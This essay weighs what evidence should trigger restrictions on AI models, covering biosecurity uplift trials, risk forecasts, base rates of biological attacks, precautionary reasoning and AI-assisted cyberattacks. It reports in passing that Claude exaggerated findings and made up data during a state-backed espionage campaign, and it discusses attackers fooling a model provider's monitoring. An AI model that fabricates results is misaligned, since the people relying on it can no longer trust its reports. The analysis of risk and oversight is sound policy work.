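The biosecurity experts' predictions fell between those of the other two groups. The virologists were the least accurate, mainly because they thought nearly a third of beginners would manage the work with the internet alone. They know this work well and apparently underestimated how hard it is to learn. They expected less from AI than the superforecasters did. The virologists' median predictions imply that models would raise the success rate by a third, while the superforecasters' imply a doubling. However, there were only 17 virologists, and the difference between their predictions and everyone else's was not statistically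 significant.

The median estimate of the outbreak risk started at 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference. After the results, 26 people lowered their estimates, 30 did not change them and nine raised them, and the median fell to 0.2%. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial's results best, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. Other news during those three months may explain some of the change.

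The forecasters lowered their estimates of novices' ability to build a virus much more than their estimates of an outbreak. This is reasonable, because someone who never thought novices were the main danger has little reason to lower their outbreak estimate when novices fail. The estimates were also closer together the second time. Parry and colleagues see this as growing consensus, but people who can see each other's answers often converge whether or not the evidence is good.

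### What a doubled risk would mean

Parry and colleagues also asked about a hypothetical repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models. If models raised novices' success rate fivefold, from 5% without them to 25% with them, the median estimate of the outbreak risk would slightly more than double, from 0.3% to 0.7%. If half of the novices succeeded with models, the estimate would rise to 1.3%.

The risk rises less than the skill because an attacker also needs the intention, the materials and a way to spread the agent. The 0.3% also includes laboratory accidents, which better-informed novices would hardly affect. If accidents made up half of the 0.3% and stayed constant, the risk of a deliberate release would have to triple for the total to double.

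Suppose three policymakers accept that a fivefold uplift doubles the risk, but one starts from the lower quartile of the forecasters' first estimates, one from the median and one from the upper quartile.

| Yearly risk before | Yearly risk after | Extra expected deaths a year if an outbreak kills 100,000 | If it kills 10 million, roughly as Covid-19 did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005% | 0.01% | 5 | 500 |
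| 0.3% | 0.6% | 300 | 30,000 |
| 1% | 2% | 1,000 | 100,000 |

If a restriction prevented a tenth of the added risk and the government valued each life at $10 million, the restriction would be worth $5 million a year to the first policymaker, $300 million to the second and $1 billion to the third, even assuming the smaller death toll. The first might pay for some tests and little else, while the third could justify spending much more. All three agree about what the trial showed but disagree about how dangerous the world was beforehand, which no uplift trial can settle.

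Nobody can undo the release of an open-weight model, so its risk should be assessed over more than one year. If the annual chance of an outbreak doubles from 0.3% to 0.6%, the chance of at least one in ten years rises from about 3% to about 6%. But the forecasters were assuming that AI in general had improved, so blocking one model would remove only that model's share of the increase.

In an earlier survey, Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic at 1.25% if AI let half of non-experts make influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% if frontier models also had to stay closed, with strong safeguards, and companies that make DNA had to screen their customers and orders. The baseline risk was 0.3%, so by these estimates the measures would together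 remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. Part of that reduction would come from DNA screening, which would not restrict any AI model.

### What could satisfy each version of the demand

Researchers can measure uplift before harm occurs, and they have already done so for written work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, models roughly quadrupled novices' odds of a correct answer. In the laboratory, a repeat of the 2025 trial with the same number of people would have roughly a 90% chance of detecting the fivefold uplift that Parry and colleagues described. But the forecasters expected slower progress. After seeing the results, they gave a median prediction for novices with models of 7% in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. Detecting a rise from 6.6% to 11% would take about 650 people in each group, and the 2025 trial had about 76. A sudden jump in uplift could therefore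 satisfy someone who asks for a laboratory result, but researchers might easily miss a gradual rise.

Misuse sometimes comes to light before a catastrophe, when an attacker fails or the police or a developer notice the planning. Nobody can arrange this, and a competent attacker will try to prevent it, so anyone who demands evidence of misuse is relying on the first serious attacker to be careless or unlucky.

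Evidence from a catastrophe comes too late to prevent that catastrophe. At the forecasters' higher figure of 0.7% a year, the average wait for an outbreak would be about 140 years. An advocate of the realised-harm version could instead accept a small harm as evidence, such as an engineered outbreak that dies out early. But whether an outbreak of a contagious disease stays small may be partly luck.

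Evidence can therefore satisfy the demand before harm occurs only if the person making the demand will accept measured uplift or an attempt that happens to fail. The forecasters evidently would change their estimates in response to measured uplift, but they were not asked to speak for the people who demand evidence. Someone can also raise an estimate from 0.3% to 0.7% and still oppose every restriction.

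### Requests met and positions kept

The sceptics got much of what they asked for. In 2023 the blogger 1a3orn complained that the alarming experiments had no control groups, and RAND and OpenAI published controlled studies within months. At the end of 2024, Peppin and colleagues asked for research on the whole chain from plan to attack. The novice trial, which had an internet-only control group, covered some of the laboratory work in that chain but not acquiring materials or spreading an agent. No responsible researcher could test the whole chain with a real weapon.

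Nobody seems to have surveyed the sceptics before and after, so it is hard to say how far they moved. *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, a 2025 article in *Science*, shares many authors with the 2024 article that called for strong evidence before "highly committal" policy. The 2025 article describes the evidence on AI-enabled biological attacks as partial, though possibly increasing, and treats experts' disagreement as a reason to produce more evidence faster. That is a small shift at most, since the same people were already asking for more research in 2024.

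RAND has published conclusions on both sides. Its 2024 study found that chatbots did not significantly help people plan an attack. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, conclude that models can already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. Different researchers wrote the second paper, about newer models, so it isn't a change of mind. Brent and McKelvey argue from examples of what models can do, and the novice trial later showed how little such abilities may help a beginner in a laboratory.

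People who believe in the risk also discount results. According to METR's post on the trial, several people revised their estimates somewhat downwards. But *LLMs Didn't Help Novices Build Viruses*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the trial measured the wrong thing, because experts will benefit from a model long before novices do. This may well be true. However, the alarms of 2023 were largely about novices, so an argument that novices matter less deserves some suspicion when it comes just after they fail. In its favour, the post proposes a definite test that compares each expert's work with and without AI. It also suggests paying participants for success, teaching them to use photographs, letting them ask questions on forums and testing specially trained open-weight models. Each suggestion is sensible, but a list this long would let someone discount almost any null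 result.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, give a better reason to doubt that the null result will last. With other researchers at SecureBio and RAND, they reread participants' notebooks and chat logs for the DNA assembly task. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the group with models as requesting the right pieces of DNA, but many had also requested wrong pieces, and only 29 used both the right pieces and a suitable method in their last attempt. Twelve of those 29 (41%) succeeded. The others might have failed at the lab work anyway, so 41% is probably a generous estimate of how many could do the manual part. Still, the result means that wrong choices in planning, often after bad advice from a model, caused many of the failures that looked like a lack of manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make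 several of these mistakes, and they suggest that a future trial could find more uplift. A repeat could prove them wrong, so their argument is more useful than a general complaint that the models were old.

Forecasters do not always revise their estimates as they said they would. In the earlier survey, the median expert said the yearly risk would be 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Most expected this to happen after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 already did so in April 2025. When Parry and colleagues later surveyed a different group, the median estimate of the yearly risk was still 0.3%. The two groups may have disagreed, or people may have decided that the test meant less than it had seemed to. The novice trial supports the second explanation. But a sceptic who had promised to accept a certain result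 could explain it away the same way.

### Triggers agreed in advance

Both sides could make this harder for themselves by agreeing beforehand which result would trigger which restriction. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024), which asked for strong evidence, also called for a blueprint matching possible conditions, such as a particular capability or a demonstrated harm, to policy responses. Transformer soon pointed out that this closely resembles the "if-then commitments" promoted by people worried about catastrophe.

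In Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of such commitments, gives an example. It applies if a model can advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance, say above 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. He imagines someone with a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. The developer must then ensure that determined users cannot get this advice and that terrorists are very unlikely to obtain the model's weights. If it can't, it must not deploy or even store the model. People who think this capability is imminent and people who think it will never arrive could both agree to the rule, since the second group would expect it to require little more than testing.

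Karnofsky was less sure about open models. He saw a case for forbidding the release of weights once a model reaches the trigger, but thought some risks might justify tighter control of closed models without justifying a ban on releasing open ones. An agreement could reflect this. For example, if a repeat of the novice trial found 25% success with models and 5% without, developers of equally capable models might have to keep the weights private until DNA companies were screening every order.

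Somebody still has to choose the number. Karnofsky's 10% is an illustration in a footnote, and there is no scientific reason to prefer it to 5% or 20%. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) finds that no single biological test can serve as a common threshold. The closest candidate is a trial with experts, but only Anthropic runs such trials, and the trials have no standard design that outsiders could replicate.

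A company that sets its own trigger can also revise it. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next capability level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. Karnofsky, who had joined the company, led the rewrite that dropped the implied promise to pause unilaterally. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he defends the change. He writes that declaring a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have had such serious consequences that he felt enormous pressure to find that it had not, although he thinks the company made no unreasonable calls.

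Karnofsky also came to think that a single risk threshold was a mistake. Anthropic turned on extra safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky calls the space between these two points the "grey zone". A model in this zone fails the precautionary standard but can't be restricted under the demonstrated-harm standard. Two triggers might therefore work better. Developers would have to add fairly cheap safeguards when they can no longer show that the risk is low. Publishing weights would be banned only when there is good evidence that the risk is high. This would still leave open-weight models in the grey zone without much protection, since users can remove most safeguards.

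Legislators could take the choice away from companies, but they are slow. Transformer's article describes a scenario in which a law takes 24 months after a model crosses the threshold, and proposes instead requiring companies now to write and keep their own commitments. The trigger may also arrive years before anyone expects it, as the virology result did. Karnofsky proposes a buffer, which means acting when tests suggest that the capability is near. That leaves more time to respond, but a sceptic can fairly object that it restricts a model before anyone has shown it to be dangerous.

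Transformer's article casts doubt on the sincerity of people who demand evidence but refuse to say what evidence would be enough. People who want restrictions deserve the same suspicion if they will not name a null result that would end the restrictions. An agreement should therefore specify which results would loosen a restriction as well as which would lead to one. A null result should count only if the trial was big enough to detect an uplift that matters. Detecting a doubling reliably would take about four times as many people as the 2025 trial had.

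## The record of biological attacks and what quiet years can show

No known biological attack has caused mass casualties in the four years since OpenAI released ChatGPT. Like the novice trial's finding, this is a null result, but it comes from a much smaller sample. It is only weak evidence that AI has not made such attacks easier, because they were so rare beforehand that four years without one were likely either way.

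### A short record

The Global Terrorism Database lists more than 200,000 terrorist events between 1970 and 2019. Only 38 of them involved biological weapons, according to the Combating Terrorism Center's *Going Viral*.

Three cases come up repeatedly. *How Prepared Are We for Possible Bioterrorist Attacks* recounts how the Rajneeshees, a religious sect in Oregon, put salmonella in food at restaurants and grocery stores in 1984. About 750 people fell ill and nobody died. Between 1990 and 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to acquire biological weapons and failed, though it made the nerve agent sarin and killed about a dozen people with it in the Tokyo subway. In autumn 2001 somebody posted anthrax spores to members of the US Congress and news organisations, killing five people. *A Review of the Question of WMD Terrorism* attributes the letters to a highly trained researcher at the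 leading US biodefence laboratory.

A chatbot might have made more difference to Aum than to the Rajneeshees, who needed little skill, or the sender of the anthrax, who already had plenty. Aum had money and scientists but made basic mistakes. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) write in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* that the cult wanted biological weapons to cause human extinction. NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* treats the failed programme as a key data point for judging the risk of bioterrorism, because there are so few other cases.

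*A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons* (Tin, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) counts plots and threats as well as attacks. It reports 123 events involving biological agents between 1990 and 2020, or about four a year. Together, these events killed 19 people and injured 59, fewer than the Rajneeshees harmed in 1984.

The number of biological attacks could be low because few people want to use biological weapons, or because few of those who want to are able to. A model that supplies know-how would matter much more in the second case, but a count of attacks cannot show which explanation is correct.

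### What zero events can rule out

If mass-casualty attacks occur independently at a constant average rate of λ per year, the probability of seeing none in n years is e^(−λn). This probability falls below 5% once λ is greater than about 3/n, so n years without an attack rule out rates above about 3/n at 95% confidence. Four quiet years therefore rule out rates above about 0.75 a year, or three attacks every four years, but nobody expected attacks that often. It would take about 300 quiet years to rule out rates above 0.01 a year, or one attack per century.

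Now suppose that the risk was 0.5% a year before ChatGPT and that AI could have doubled it to 1%. The probability of four quiet years is 96.1% if AI doubled the risk and 98.0% if it had no effect. Someone who initially thought the two possibilities equally likely should lower their estimate of the chance of a doubling from 50% to 49.5%. They would need about 600 quiet years in a row to favour the lower rate by 20 to 1, and even at that rate, the chance of an attack within 600 years is 95%.

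An attack would not settle the question either, because at least one attack in four years is only about twice as likely at the higher rate. It would move even odds to two to one in favor of the higher rate. Investigators might learn much more from the attacker's computer, if they found it.

Quiet years are better evidence against high estimates. *A Review of the Question of WMD Terrorism* reports that after the anthrax letters, several prominent people predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon within five or ten years. If there were an even chance of such an attack with a biological weapon within five years, the rate would be about 14% a year, and the chance of 25 years without one would be only 3%. In 2008 a commission created by the US Congress judged that terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction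 somewhere by the end of 2013. *The bioscience revolution & the biological weapons threat* says that the commission arguably did not substantiate this forecast, and that it may have encouraged the view that the biological threat is exaggerated.

On this evidence, the people who doubted those forecasts were right. But today's forecasts are much lower. The median first estimate in the forecasting study was a 0.3% chance per year of a major outbreak of human origin. At that rate, the chance of 25 years without one is 93%.

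### Events that are easier to count

A harm that occurs about 100 times a year is much easier to study. Random counts of this kind have a standard deviation, or typical chance fluctuation, equal to the square root of their average, so here it is 10. A 20% rise, from 100 to 120, is two standard deviations, so one year of data would make chance an unlikely explanation, though something other than AI could still have caused the rise. Waiting for evidence of misuse is therefore more reasonable where misuse is frequent and visible, as it is with some cyberattacks.

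Biological plots and threats fall between the two extremes. The table shows what would happen over four years if AI doubled the rate of each kind of event.

| Kind of event | Expected number without AI | Expected number if AI doubles the rate | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-casualty attacks, at 0.5% a year | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Biological plots, threats and attacks, at 4 a year | 16 | 32 | 4 |
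| A common harm, at 100 a year | 400 | 800 | 20 |

People who want evidence before any restriction can reasonably answer the charge that they are waiting for a disaster by asking governments to count precursors to attacks. A doubling of those precursors should be visible within a few years, though a 20% rise would take about 25 years to reach two standard deviations.

However, the record of attacks is hard to use in practice. Two-thirds of the events that Tin and colleagues counted involved ricin, anthrax or botulinum toxin, none of which normally spreads from person to person. A rise in ricin plots would be little evidence about the risk of an engineered pandemic, and serious attempts to make a contagious virus are too rare for a count to be useful. Counts also depend heavily on definitions. Millett and Snyder-Beattie found estimates of the rate of biological crimes and terrorism that ranged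 from 0.35 to 3.5 a year. The data also arrive late. The latest version of the database available to Tin and colleagues in December 2022 stopped at the end of 2020. The database relies on public sources, so it misses any plot that the police foiled and kept secret.

Investigators can learn more from a single failed attempt than a count of attacks would show. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, led research in which members of Aum, some of them on death row, explained how the cult had gone about its biological work. A similar investigation of someone who had planned an attack with advice from a chatbot could show whether the advice had helped.

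### Estimating large attacks from small ones

Researchers can also use small attacks to estimate how often large ones will happen. Millett and Snyder-Beattie draw on earlier work which found that deaths from chemical and biological terrorism follow a power law. The share of attacks that kill at least N people is roughly 1/√N, so attacks that kill at least ten times as many people are only about three times as rare. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume one attack a year, which makes the chance of an attack that kills at least 100,000 people 1/√100,000, or about 0.3% a year.

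This estimate happens to match the forecasters' median, but it depends heavily on the assumption that every attack kills at least one person. One review that Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite lists 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014, and only the anthrax letters killed anyone. If we assume one deadly attack in 43 years instead of one every year, the estimate falls below 0.01%. The power law is also based partly on chemical attacks, whose effects are not contagious. Millett and Snyder-Beattie offer their figures only as rough comparisons of scale.

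If the power law is even approximately right, rare large attacks account for most of the expected deaths. The 19 deaths that Tin and colleagues counted over 31 years average 0.6 a year, whereas a 0.3% yearly chance of an attack that kills 100,000 people adds 300 expected deaths a year. An average based on decades of data can therefore be hundreds of times too low because the large attack has not happened yet.

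The power law also offers some support to Scott Alexander, the blogger who would wait for a "first foreshock". Only about one in 32 attacks that killed at least 100 people would kill 100,000, so a smaller disaster would probably come first. This is less reassuring for contagious diseases, because a small outbreak can become a large one without a second attack.

### Models change faster than the evidence

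This arithmetic assumes a constant rate, but AI models have improved greatly since 2022, so most of the four quiet years provide evidence about models that few people still use. If models first became useful to attackers in mid-2025, only about a year and a half of the quiet period is relevant, and the upper limit on the rate rises from 0.75 to two attacks a year. Attackers also need time to prepare. Aum pursued its weapons for about five years, so a group that started work with the models of 2025 might not be ready yet.

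Millett and Snyder-Beattie similarly say of their own estimates that historical data leave out what they consider the main source of future risk, technology that makes advanced weapons much easier to build. Waiting longer does not solve this, because the models will keep improving.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, recommends that regulators facing irreversible harms of unknown size and likelihood give something up now to keep the "option" of preventing the harm later. This general proposal could apply to the release of open weights, since keeping a model's weights private for a while preserves such an option.

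Delaying the release of a model's weights can be worthwhile if the developer uses the time to learn whether the model is dangerous. In an invented example, releasing the weights would bring $10 billion in benefits if the model is safe, but there is a 4% chance that it would instead cause a $200 billion disaster. Releasing them now is worth $1.6 billion on average. Waiting a year would reduce the benefits to $9 billion. If the developer finds out during that year whether the model is dangerous, and releases the weights only if it is safe, waiting is worth $8.6 billion on average. If the developer learns nothing and releases them anyway, waiting is worth only $0.6 billion.

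A developer might learn a good deal from a year of laboratory trials but would learn almost nothing from a year of watching for catastrophes. Anyone who wants to delay a release should therefore be able to explain what tests the delay is for. Delay can also do irreversible harm, for example if it holds up research on a treatment and patients die in the meantime.

### Whether survivors see a biased record

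Nobody would survive to record a catastrophe that killed everyone, so the historical record also can't include one. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that people who rely on that record therefore systematically underestimate how often such events happen.

In one of their examples, a supervolcano has a 50% chance of erupting in each period, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving an eruption. Out of 100 possible histories of a single period, 50 have no eruption, 5 have an eruption with survivors, and 45 end in extinction. People who are alive to check will find an eruption in 5 of 55 histories, or 9%, although the true rate is 50%.

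Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that humanity's long survival is itself evidence against such frequent eruptions. With these odds, humanity would have about a 6 in a million chance of lasting 20 periods. Thomas shows that this evidence cancels out the bias, so the observed frequency over a long record is a good guide to the true one. He imagines a Martian who watches the Earth from safety and would have survived even if humanity had died out. The Martian and the human survivor know the same facts about the eruptions, so they should reach the same estimate.

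Thomas seems to have the stronger argument, but the dispute matters little for biological attacks short of extinction. An attack that killed 10 million people would leave more than 99% of humanity alive to record it. A lack of survivors has therefore barely distorted the record of such attacks, and the main problem with that record is that it is short.

### Precaution without probabilities

Millett and Snyder-Beattie object to ignoring the danger until its probability can be estimated, even if the record cannot supply one. They argue that uncertainty about a very small risk usually makes the expected risk larger. Suppose an expert's best guess is 0.01% a year, but there is a one in ten chance that the true figure is 1%. The average is then about 0.11%, eleven times the best guess.

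In *‘We simply do not know’* (2024), Sunstein considers the harder case, in which people can describe the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them. The title quotes the economist John Maynard Keynes, who described several techniques people fall back on in this situation, such as assuming that the future will resemble the present, and thought them liable to collapse. Sunstein's example of this assumption is someone who infers from the harmlessness of past inventions that AI will not cause horrific harm.

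An alternative is to follow the maximin rule and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In an example Sunstein borrows from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, one option leads to either $100 or being shot, and the other to either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone with no idea of the probabilities has good reason to take the second option.

Real choices are rarely so easy, because avoiding the worst case usually costs more than $50. Sunstein thinks maximin makes most sense if one option's worst case is far worse than the other's, the possible gains do not differ hugely, and following the rule does not itself cause very large losses. Mandatory testing of AI models meets these conditions fairly easily. A ban on publishing weights is harder to justify this way, because researchers and small firms would lose a good deal, although they could still pay to use closed models. Sunstein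 still concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable against a genuine catastrophe of unknown probability when waiting to learn more would be imprudent.

Sunstein (2006) also makes a political argument for precaution in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, noting that politicians may delay without justification when they would have to pay for precautions immediately and the benefits would come much later. A demand for demonstrated harm can give them a respectable reason to delay.

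Other legal scholars apply this reasoning to AI with fewer reservations. Tokson's *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024) recommends a maximin approach and calls SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed soon afterwards, a small step in the right direction. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* goes further and argues that the right to life in international law already obliges states to reduce the risk that AI will cause human extinction.

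### The objection that this proves too much

People can imagine an unlimited number of catastrophes. Sunstein himself describes a society that faces as many as 1,000 hazards, each with an unknown probability of catastrophe. If it spends heavily to eliminate even one, it may have nothing left for dangers that are merely terrible but 90% likely. He also notes that earlier writers offered genetically modified crops and nuclear power as clear cases for precaution, and that these examples now look badly out of date.

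Precautions can also lead to disasters. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, calls the strongest form of the principle "literally paralyzing" because doing nothing and regulating strictly both create risks. A ban on open models might leave vaccine researchers with worse tools or give a few companies dangerous power, and a pessimist could predict a catastrophe from either. Stewart objects more formally in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, showing that some precise versions of the principle contradict other criteria for making decisions, even when people cannot assign probabilities.

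The legal scholar John McGinnis takes the objection furthest in *The Folly of Regulating against AI's Existential Threat* (2022). He argues that regulators would hold back AI in general because they cannot tell which lines of research threaten human existence, especially when the danger is neither imminent nor probable. He adds that national rules might give rogue states an advantage, and that no international agreement would work because governments cannot verify research inside other countries. He would rather subsidise the development of AI that poses no such threat, which he expects would also add to knowledge of the dangers.

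McGinnis published this in July 2022, a few months before ChatGPT, and was arguing against the regulation of research. His first argument is weaker against rules on releasing a finished model, because a tester can examine what that model does. His argument about other countries still applies to open weights, which people can download from abroad. But his claim that the danger is improbable needs evidence as much as the opposite claim does, and a lack of past disasters is very little evidence for it.

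Defenders of precaution need a way to exclude fanciful dangers. Gardiner proposes considering only credible threats, and Sunstein reports this condition as an important part of the argument. An engineered pandemic meets the condition fairly well, because most of its ingredients have precedents. The influenza of 1918 killed more than 50 million people, the Soviet Union developed biological agents that resisted treatment, and Japan's biological attacks on China in the Second World War caused one outbreak that killed an estimated 30,000. Aum intended to kill on a large scale. These precedents show that biological weapons are dangerous, but they provide no evidence that a particular AI model makes them easier to build. That claim needs separate evidence, such as a measurement of uplift.

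Scenarios in which a superintelligent AI escapes human control have weaker precedents. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that the Industrial Revolution and past accidents with mass deaths provide no evidence about whether anyone will build such a system or lose control of it. Tokson answers that people can divide the scenario into steps, estimate the probability of each from comparable events, and multiply the probabilities. For the step in which AI becomes dangerous to humans, he points to the species that humans have driven to extinction. The method is sound, but its result is still a guess because the estimates for the steps are guesses.

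Biological misuse suits this method better because researchers can measure some of the steps, including how much a model helps novices and how easily people can buy the materials. The results may still be imprecise. Gryphon Scientific, a contractor on several of the early chatbot studies, estimated the yearly chance that an accident in US research on potential pandemic viruses would start a global pandemic. Its estimate ranged from 0.002% to 0.1%, a fifty-fold difference, even though estimating the risk of accidents doesn't require guessing what an attacker might want.

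## Cyberattacks, where misuse has been observed

Biological attacks are too rare to provide much evidence, but hackers now use AI often enough to satisfy a demand for observed misuse, and in many cases a demand for realised harm. They have used it to steal government records, extort companies and expose people's political affiliations. Hacking is therefore a fair test of whether waiting for evidence of harm can work.

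### What Anthropic and Dream reported

In September 2025 Anthropic noticed that a group it believes to be sponsored by the Chinese state was using Claude to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Claude did 80–90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. The attackers got into only a handful of the organisations. Claude sometimes exaggerated its findings or made up data, so the attackers had to check its results.

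Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes the most notable cases the company had stopped since December 2025. Suspected Russian spies targeted more than 20 organisations, many of them connected to Ukraine or military drones. Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. A lone French-speaking activist attacked 42 organisations, including European political parties and media outlets, and broke into at least 14. None of the attackers relied on a technique new to defenders, but every class of attacker Anthropic investigated had adopted the way of working that the company considered exceptional in 2025.

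In August 2026 the Israeli security company Dream announced that it had discovered a cyberattack without access to any AI company's records. Its researchers found an online archive of nearly 1,400 files left by AI agents, programs that let a model carry out a series of actions by itself. The files recorded a four-day attack on an Asian government, which the Financial Times identified as Taiwan's. According to CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan*, the attackers built their system from two open-source agent programs, Hermes and OpenClaw, and took more than 2,500 personnel records.

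### Doubts about the disclosures

Security specialists complained that they could not check the 2025 report. Their main objection, The Stack reported, was that Anthropic had published no "indicators of compromise", the technical traces that let other organisations search their own systems for the same attacker. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a US senator that people who wanted regulatory capture were manipulating him, and accused Anthropic of spreading fear so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. The accusation is odd because the report described misuse of Anthropic's own closed model and did not ask for limits on open ones.

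The complaint about evidence was fairer, and Anthropic's 2026 report lists such traces for several cases. Microsoft had also described one of the Russian group's methods that July, which provides some corroboration. But only Anthropic has the records of what the attackers asked Claude, so outsiders can't check how much it contributed.

Dream's account is harder to check. Blanchard and Satter (2026) report in *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* that the company declined to share its data with Reuters. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed that overseas hackers had attacked government agencies in July using both manual work and AI agents. Neither Reuters nor Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* (2026) quotes the ministry as confirming Dream's figures or naming a country. *The Agentic AI threat cluster* (2026), by the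 security company Tenable, nevertheless attributes the figures to the ministry, though it acknowledges that only Dream has published an analysis of the archive.

Some accounts also make the attack sound worse than the evidence supports. Lagonsin (2026), in *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach*, writes that the agents moved into a nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies, but the passage from Dream that CyberScoop quotes describes only scanning them for weaknesses. Collin Hogue-Spears of the security company Black Duck points out in TechRadar's *World-first autonomous ‘end-to-end’ AI attack against Taiwan tied to Chinese hackers* (2026) that the summary of Dream's report says the attackers installed back doors, while the report's detailed account describes a blocked attempt.

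Hogue-Spears also notes that Dream does not name the model behind the agents. Hermes and OpenClaw are agent software, which can run on an open or a closed model. CyberScoop and TechRadar, however, both write that the attackers used open-source AI models, and TechRadar counts eight models, which was the number of agents working at once. The AI Incident Database (2026) lists only "large language models" alongside the agent software. The Taiwan attack is therefore good evidence that hackers use open-source agents, but it is not yet a documented case of open-weight model misuse.

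All the parties to these disputes have interests at stake. Anthropic promotes Claude as a tool for cyber defence, Dream sells security to governments, and LeCun's employer had published open-weight models. Even so, the ministry's statement makes it hard to dismiss the Taiwan case as marketing.

### What the attackers would have done anyway

In its 2026 report, Anthropic defines uplift as how much more harm an attacker caused with AI than without it. The company's analysts look for changes in speed (how quickly an attack proceeds), scale (how many targets the attacker can handle) and depth. Depth seems to mean how far the attacker gets into each system and how much specialist knowledge is available during the attack.

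The analysts can see from their records what happened with AI, but they rely on their own judgement for the other side of the comparison, for example when they say that a campaign would have needed many skilled people a year earlier.

How many of the activist's 14 break-ins were due to AI depends on what would have happened without it. If the activist could have managed four without any AI, AI added ten. If the activist would otherwise have joined a skilled group that broke into the same 14 targets, AI added none. If the activist could have managed only four without AI, but another model would have worked just as well as Claude, AI added ten and Claude added none. Anthropic's records would be the same in all three cases.

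Speed is also hard to interpret without a baseline. Some of the breaches Anthropic describes took two to three hours, but ransomware attacks now take less than an hour, according to Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI cybersecurity official cited in *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026), a Reuters story in Insurance Journal. She also says that most threats still do not involve AI. Scale can mislead too. One propaganda network in Anthropic's report published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, but hardly anyone seems to have engaged with them.

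The 80–90% figure from 2025 is the share of the work that Claude did, though people sometimes cite it as a measure of uplift. If people would otherwise have done all of that work by hand, the same staff could run five to ten times as many operations with Claude. But hackers have long automated much of it with ordinary software, and this group relied overwhelmingly on existing open-source tools, so the real gain was probably smaller.

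National and industry statistics have the same gap. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites an estimate by the security company CrowdStrike that attacks by AI-using adversaries rose 89% between 2024 and 2025. But if attackers who used AI carried out 100 of 1,000 attacks in the first year and 189 of 1,000 in the second, their attacks would have risen 89% while the total stayed the same. CSIS also cites a Microsoft finding that people were 4.5 times as likely to click on AI-generated phishing emails as on traditional ones. This is more informative because it compares attacks with and without AI, though a click is only one step towards a theft.

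Sometimes an attacker is so evidently unskilled that we can infer AI helped him, even without knowing what he could have done alone. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a young man in Addis Ababa who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to hack at least 14 companies. He gave the models vague instructions and let them work out the details. He also edited his own CV on a hacked server he was using to launch attacks, so investigators learned his name and where he had studied. It is hard to believe that he would have done as well without the models. CSIS, however, expects the largest gains to go to moderately skilled groups, who can recognise a model's mistakes but used to lack the staff for large operations.

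Controlled studies should be easier to run for hacking than for biology, because researchers can build a simulated network and let people attack it legally. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) already runs models on such networks without human help. Comparing teams of people who have a model with teams who don't would show how much difference the model makes.

### Where nobody keeps a record

Anthropic found its cases because it can examine what people ask Claude to do. The security blogger Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, compares using a closed model to "hiding in a panopticon", a prison where guards can see every cell. An attacker may fool the provider for weeks, but the provider keeps a record of the targets and methods and can share it with defenders. The developer of a downloadable model has no such record when someone runs the model privately.

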